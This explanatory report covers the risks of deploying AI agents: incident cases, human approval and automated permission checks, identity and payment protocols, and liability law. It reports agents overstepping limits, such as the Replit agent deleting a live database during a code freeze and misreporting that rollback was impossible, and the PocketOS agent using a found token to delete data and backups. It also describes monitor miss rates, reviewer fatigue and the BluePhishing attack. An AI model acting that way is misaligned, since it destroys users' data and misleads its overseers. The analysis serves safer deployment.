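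Whatever the answer, the harness should log the request, the action and the name of whoever approved it. The agencies advise keeping agents from writing to these logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete one before it is carried out. Even an intact log can be misleading, as one of their hypothetical examples shows. A firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out those actions.

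Finally, somebody has to restore the booking. If the finance team learns of the cancellation only when its client arrives, the log will show what happened, but the team will still need a table.

### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted data from the live database of a project run by Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. The project was under a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

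The main missing safeguard was a barrier between the development and production databases. Replit then made this separation automatic, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent's wrong answer about recovery, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, so people should check recovery options directly in the backup system.

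The second case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command.

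According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call deleted PocketOS's database and the attached backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

Several safeguards had failed. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Somebody had left the token where the agent could read it. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions made through the interface and to the deletion of backups.

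Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because Railway already had safer routes in April and the agent could bypass them by using a long-lived token with broad access.

Amazon disputes the cause of a third incident, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a *Financial Times* report on an interruption involving Amazon's programming agent Kiro. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The two explanations can both be true, since bad access settings can allow an agent to take a damaging action. Amazon now requires a colleague's review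 before anyone gets access to live systems.

Recovery doesn't always go so well. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster attributes the loss to "the human factor", so it isn't certain that the agent was to blame.

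### When to involve a person

Firms can place human supervision at four points in an agent's work, and many combine them.

| Design | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Short jobs with serious consequences | Long jobs, because requests pile up and attention fades |
| Approve risky steps | Jobs with a few recognisable dangers, such as payments | Risks that nobody listed or the checker misses |
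| Review at the end | Drafts and code that take effect only after acceptance | Emails, payments and deletions that have already happened |
| Intervene during the run | Work that goes off course gradually | Sudden damage, or runs that nobody is watching |

The first design would require the dinner's host to approve every page the agent opened. The last design would let the host redirect an agent that was looking in the wrong part of town, but nobody at PocketOS could have intervened within nine seconds.

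Reviewing an agent's work at the end is safer when software can delay the work's effects until after the review. Railway's website, for example, can collect an agent's changes and show them together before any take effect, while they are still easy to reject. This works less well for booking a restaurant room for a dinner, because the agent has to contact the restaurant to find out whether a room is free.

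Most firms seem to require human approval for risky steps only. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by The Paypers, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and required human review for riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously.

The ten-day research project described earlier also involved people only in a few important decisions. Nijkamp and colleagues had a separate model review the plan and evidence before expensive experiments and before the agent claimed a result. Thirty such reviews produced seven critical findings. Even small tasks went to a stronger model if an error would have serious consequences.

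### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may pay more attention to plans, or they may reject some safe plans because they want something different.

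In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had already seen 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may be more careful. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were equally low at the start. The decline suggests that each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective.

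A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or set the program to run typed commands without approval. A firm that requires approval of every step may therefore get much less supervision than its policy suggests.

### Automatic permission checks

Developers increasingly have a second model decide which of an agent's actions to allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Some actions skip it, such as reading a file, which changes nothing, or editing a file inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions go to the second model, which first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders the same evidence at greater length.

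The second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the second model to approve a bad action, and removes web pages and tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

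The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut the first rate to 0.4% but raised the second to 17%, so users get fewer interruptions but face more risk. The table shows how the results varied between tests.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic | Not applicable | 0.4% |
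| 52 real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| AmPermBench, with deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% represents about nine actions, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic made or commissioned all the tests except the last, AmPermBench. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios for it, about jobs such as restarting a service or cancelling a task. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 were dangerous, and the check let through 115 of those. Some of the 115 may have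 been file edits that skip the second model, and Anthropic has since improved the check.

Still, the gap between 11% and 81% makes sense, because the testers' commands were plainly dangerous, while in AmPermBench the difficulty was often whether the user had authorised the action. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The cancelled table raises the same problem, since cancelling a booking looks harmless unless someone checks whose booking it is.

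Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little in the tester experiment. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so together they would have blocked 89.6% instead of 89.0%. People may do better if they see only the few requests that a check can't settle, but the experiment didn't test that.

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the check than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

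### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a task is worth $60 if the agent succeeds, which it does 90% of the time, and a check that costs $10 catches every failure. With the check, the firm makes 0.9 × $60 − $10 = $44 on average. Without it, the firm makes $54 minus a tenth of the damage from an undetected failure. Checking is therefore more profitable when an undetected failure would cause more than $100 in damage.

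More generally, let *f* be the agent's failure rate, *d* the share of failures the check catches, *c* the cost of the check and *D* the damage from an undetected failure. Checking pays when

*D* > *c*/(*f* × *d*)

The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula because the firm earns the same $54 from successful work either way. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

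| Change to the example | Damage above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| The agent succeeds 99% of the time | $1,000 |
| The check catches half of the failures | $200 |
| The check catches 13.6% of the failures, like the testers | $735 |
| The check also rejects 5% of good work | $127 |
| The agent can try once more after a caught failure, with another check | $56 |
| An automatic check costs 10 cents and catches half of the failures | $2 |

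With an inattentive reviewer, the firm pays the full $10 and still suffers most of the damage. A cheap automatic check can be worthwhile even if it misses many mistakes. The row with a second attempt uses the same 90% chance of success, which is optimistic because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Making an action reversible can be better than checking it. A $10 check is worth paying for if a wrongly deleted record costs $500 to recreate, but it costs more than it saves if a backup cuts that $500 to $20.

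The calculation also needs a failure rate, which a firm can learn only by checking. An agent that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 checks in a row, so 30 good results don't show that it is 99% reliable. Showing that with similar confidence would take about 300 checks without a failure. Averages are also a poor guide to disasters, because a firm that permanently loses its only customer database may not survive long enough to benefit from skipping checks on other tasks.

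### How many firms have seen an agent exceed its limits

In a 2026 survey, 65% of enterprises reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. The consultancy Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). According to TechInformed, they worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence sells security for agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

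The 65% combines the roughly 29% of firms that reported a measurable effect on the organisation with the nearly 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm. Some of those near-misses may be evidence that supervision worked. The figure is also a share of firms rather than actions, so a company whose agents take a million actions a month and exceed their scope once counts the same as one where it happens every day.

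With 202 respondents, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a figure of 53%, from a survey commissioned by Zenity, another security vendor. Both figures leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

The answers about safeguards are probably more useful. In the first survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. Cequence says the rest relied on broad standing permissions. About a third of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. About 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

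Abandoned projects add to the problem. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped, and many left behind working credentials and access to live systems. Another agent could find and use those credentials, much as the PocketOS agent used a token stored on its user's machine.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is stricter than most firms' practice. Nearly half of the firms in the Cequence survey were already expanding agents across several departments and live workflows.

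The agencies want firms to start with a small set of permitted actions, expand it when evaluations justify it, and narrow it after failures. By default, an agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person. Human approval should always be required for high-impact actions and for those where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. For the highest-stakes actions, they suggest requiring several agents and a person to agree. They also advise considering simpler solutions first, including dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

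The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want firms to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Their guidance contains dozens of recommendations but doesn't estimate what they cost or how well they work, so a small firm will struggle to decide which to adopt first. Narrow permissions and delayed deletion are good first steps, because they still protect the firm when a tired employee approves the wrong request.

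## Identity, payment and responsibility for losses

A firm can limit what its agent may do, but outsiders can't see those limits. When an agent visits an online shop to buy a projector, the shop may see only an ordinary browser. Before taking the order, the shop would want to know which software is placing it, whom the software acts for, what that person authorised and who pays if something goes wrong. Human customers answer most of these questions by logging in and entering a card number. But a criminal's program can also do both, and an agent can do them without its user knowing what it is buying.

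### One purchase, from spending limit to dispute

Suppose an office manager wants a projector for no more than $200, delivered by Thursday. The manager approves those terms on a phone, and the phone signs them with a private key, a secret number that only the phone holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed $200 to $2,000.

When the agent opens a shop's website, the company that operates the agent signs each request with its private key. The shop can look up the matching public key and learn which company's software sent the request. The signature also covers the shop's address and the time, so a thief who copies it can't use it at another shop or a week later.

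The agent picks a projector for $180. The shop compares the basket with the manager's signed terms, then signs the basket so it can't later claim that the agent ordered a different model. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only at this shop and only up to a set amount. The manager's bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the manager to confirm.

On Friday, the manager disputes the charge. If the manager says that nobody authorised the purchase, the signed terms are strong evidence that somebody with the phone authorised it. If the projector never arrived, the shop owes a refund whatever anyone signed. If it arrived but is too dim for the room, the manager may have no claim, because the terms didn't mention brightness.

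A valid signature therefore shows only that the purchase was authorized, not that it was wise or that the seller was honest. A fake shop can also sign a basket, so a payment to one of the scam sites described earlier would pass every check.

### What the main schemes prove

That example combines features of several schemes, each of which covers only part of the purchase.

| Scheme | What it proves | What it can't prove | Signs of adoption |
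|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | Which operator sent the request | Whom the agent acts for and what they wanted | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests; Cloudflare and other security firms check them |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Which registered agent is acting in a company's systems | That its maker is honest | Generally available by May 2026 |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | That the user signed certain terms or a certain basket | That the terms were sensible or the goods exist | More than 60 organisations backed it at launch in September 2025 |
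| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent, and whether it came to browse or pay | On its own, exactly what the user asked for | Visa reported hundreds of agent purchases by December 2025 |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | That a payment token is valid for this seller and amount | That the agent chose well | Launched with Etsy in September 2025; OpenAI turned towards merchants' own checkouts in March 2026 |

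Signed requests identify an agent more reliably than the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Any program can put any name in that string, but forging a signature requires the operator's private key. However, signing is voluntary, and an agent that doesn't sign can still look like a person's browser, so a shop can use signatures to admit agents it trusts but not to detect the others. Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on its user's computer, because the user could extract a key stored there.

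Google's protocol covers the user's authority in the most detail. A user who is present signs the exact basket, and one who will be away signs the terms in advance. Signing in advance is closer to what a semi-autonomous agent needs, but it leaves more to dispute because the terms are in ordinary language. If the manager complains, somebody has to decide what a term such as "a projector for a large room" means.

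Visa's protocol adds a reference for the agent's operator from a company that shops already deal with, so each shop doesn't have to judge every operator itself. With OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the user confirms the order in the chat and Stripe issues a limited payment token. The shop can still decline the order and is still responsible for delivery and returns.

Lists of partners and pilot purchases are weak evidence of ordinary use in late 2026, and public counts of agent purchases are scarce. In the traffic data described earlier, completed transactions were the smallest category of agents' visits in 2025, which suggests that agent purchases started from a low level.

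### Agent identities in company directories, and BluePhishing

Inside a company, an agent usually deals with the company's own software, which looks up each account in a directory. Microsoft has extended its directory, Entra, to agents. An administrator or software supplier first makes a blueprint, a template that fixes how agents of one kind are created and how they prove their identity. A firm could use one blueprint to create a separate identity for each department's expenses agent, then give each identity its own permissions and log. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), every agent must be able to keep a credential secret, which rules out ordinary apps running on a user's device.

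Blueprints make many agents easier to manage, but they concentrate risk. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warned in June that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint gains access to every agent identity made from it, even in other companies. Third-party applications already carry the same risk.

In November, Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) described a way to misuse blueprints without breaking into one. An outsider offers a blueprint that looks like a legitimate agent product, and an employee of the target company consents to it. The outsider can then create agent identities in that company's cloud. Antipov (2026) points out in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* that this doesn't require stealing a password. Changing the employee's password probably wouldn't remove the intruder, who has separate accounts.

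eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes a demonstration by Proofpoint's researchers, which is evidence that the method works but not that it is common. Some coverage, including Fadilpašić's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), instead presented it as a method criminals were using.

In this attack, the directory correctly identifies the agent and records that an employee approved it, but the employee was wrong about who had made the agent. A firm can reduce the risk by letting only a few trained administrators approve outside blueprints and by regularly deleting identities nobody recognises.

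In October, Nair (2026) reported in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* that Microsoft was already tightening its defaults for who could register blueprints and what permissions agents received. But limiting who can register blueprints inside a company wouldn't by itself stop an employee from consenting to one registered elsewhere.

### What developers disclose

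A shop that has identified an agent's operator may still learn little about how the agent behaves. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents in their index and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items (56%). Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Most agents didn't disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI.

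The index records what developers had published by the end of 2025, and its researchers didn't test the agents. Some developers may have run evaluations and kept the results private, and some will have published more since. But private results can't help a restaurant decide whether to accept bookings from an agent, or help an insurer set a price.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Many websites would rather keep agents out than identify and serve them. They can block suspicious traffic, demand a CAPTCHA or ban agents in their terms of use. Amazon has done more than most to test in court how far such control extends.

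Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity got around a technical barrier within 24 hours after Amazon introduced it in August 2025. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

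Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It won a temporary order against Comet's agent in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026), but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it about a week later.

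On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction blocking Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges read as meaning a person. They held that Comet's agent is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the technical facts behind this. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon from there.

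Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. In its appeal, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users chose. The judges shared part of this concern because treating the agent's visits as hacking could expose users to prosecution.

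Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display a page. In asking for a rehearing, it argued that site owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

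The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for its agent's actions, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied on those terms. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, is based largely on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the main ground for the August ruling would no longer hold.

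The contract claim could succeed even if the hacking accusation fails. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won on the hacking law in the same appeals court, but a lower court later found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. With an agent, however, the customer has usually agreed to the site's terms, so the site might have a contract claim against the customer as well as the developer.

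### Lost advertising and the customer's account

Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, in September. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, the specific objections are that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Both statements about login details could be true, because a system can store a password where the model can't access it.

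Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that advertises Amazon's products as part of its own service. It fits less well when a customer has an agent use their existing Amazon account, which is more like asking an assistant to pick up an order.

Advertising revenue is another likely reason for the resistance. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If that revenue were proportional to human shopping, moving 1% of purchases to agents that ignored advertisements would cost Amazon about $690 million a year. Comet's agent works from screenshots that include the advertisements, so Perplexity was only partly right when it told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's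 advertising. In the *CAVEAT* tests, sponsored placement and other sales techniques greatly changed what agents bought, so advertisers may eventually pay to reach agents too.

### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

In law, an agent is normally a person or company that can owe duties and be sued. Software is neither, so courts have to decide who is legally responsible for its actions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states adopted decades ago, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The projector order would therefore probably bind the office manager's firm. The act lets individuals cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, but it does not clearly help a user whose own agent made the mistake.

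Under payment law, who bears a loss depends heavily on whether the payment was authorised. Federal law limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A person who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop has probably given it at least apparent authority. Courts have rarely applied these rules to AI agents. The table applies them to an individual's purchases with a US credit card.

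| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief's agent uses a stolen card | The bank or the merchant |
| The seller never delivers | The seller, or its bank if the seller has disappeared |
| The agent buys a poor product that the seller described honestly | The user, unless the seller accepts returns |
| The agent exceeds a limit that the shop couldn't see | The user, who might have a claim against the developer |
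| The agent exceeds a signed limit that the shop had received | Unsettled, but the user has a much better case |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a stranger | Unsettled |

Signed terms therefore protect the user as well as the shop. If the terms set a $200 limit, a shop that received them can hardly say it believed the agent had authority to spend $2,000.

The last case is the hardest because the attacker had no authority to take the money, but the agent that paid did have authority to pay. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gave users more freedom to send agents to Amazon, but the judges limited it to computer access. If courts extended its reasoning to payments, they might treat users as having made every payment their agents made, which could leave users with more of the losses.

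The chance of recovering lost money also depends on how it was paid. An individual who pays a fake shop by credit card can usually dispute the charge when nothing arrives. Someone who willingly sends a bank transfer has much weaker protection in the United States, so the $150 rental deposit in the scam tests would be harder to recover than a card payment of the same size.

Companies that deploy agents have had little success blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had received wrong information from its website's chatbot about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was small and doesn't bind other courts, but California has since adopted a similar principle in law. From January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used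 an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

A new European Union directive treats software as a product, and member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, so it could help someone whose photographs an agent destroyed, but not someone whose agent paid too much for a projector.

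### Standards bodies and insurers in 2026

Public bodies have so far mostly written guidance. In January, Singapore published a governance framework for agents, which recommends that organisations limit agents' access in advance and keep named people accountable for them. In February, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards that includes identity and authorisation. Neither gives banks a rule for who should refund a payment that an agent made because of a hidden instruction.

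Some insurers have moved to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse certain claims under a firm's ordinary liability policy. Specialist insurers offer separate cover, but they have few past losses to base prices on, and Staufer and colleagues' findings suggest that they can't rely on published safety evaluations either. A firm should check whether its existing policies cover an agent's mistakes before giving the agent a budget.

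### Open access or the site owner's control

Agents would be much more useful if users had a right to send them anywhere the users can go themselves. Without that right, a large marketplace could admit its own assistant and refuse everyone else's. Amazon's position is awkward because its "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to buy from other companies' websites. Civil liberties groups also supported Perplexity. A brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others backed its appeal, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

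Site owners also have good reasons to want control. They pay for the extra traffic, handle the disputes and have to stop hostile programs, which may look the same as helpful ones. A restaurant might lose a Friday's income if agents booked five tables for each customer and cancelled four. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that site owners need power to resist attacks but expects them to claim more than they need. He also worries that customers could break a contract just by using an agent on a site whose terms they hadn't read.

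Agents that identify themselves are easier to block, which makes identification difficult for both sides. Perplexity had little reason to label its agent after Amazon said it would refuse the agent access, but without a label Amazon had little reason to trust it. Signed requests solve the technical part of this problem, but honest operators will use them only if signing doesn't usually get their agents blocked.

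The most defensible compromise would require agents to identify themselves, and let sites refuse them for what they do, such as flooding a booking system, but not merely for being agents. The case for access is strongest when an agent uses a customer's existing account at a dominant marketplace, and weakest at a small site that can't afford to check who is visiting. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on such rules, and how payments would work if they do. Until they agree or a legislature decides for them, sites may still block agents that are capable of shopping.
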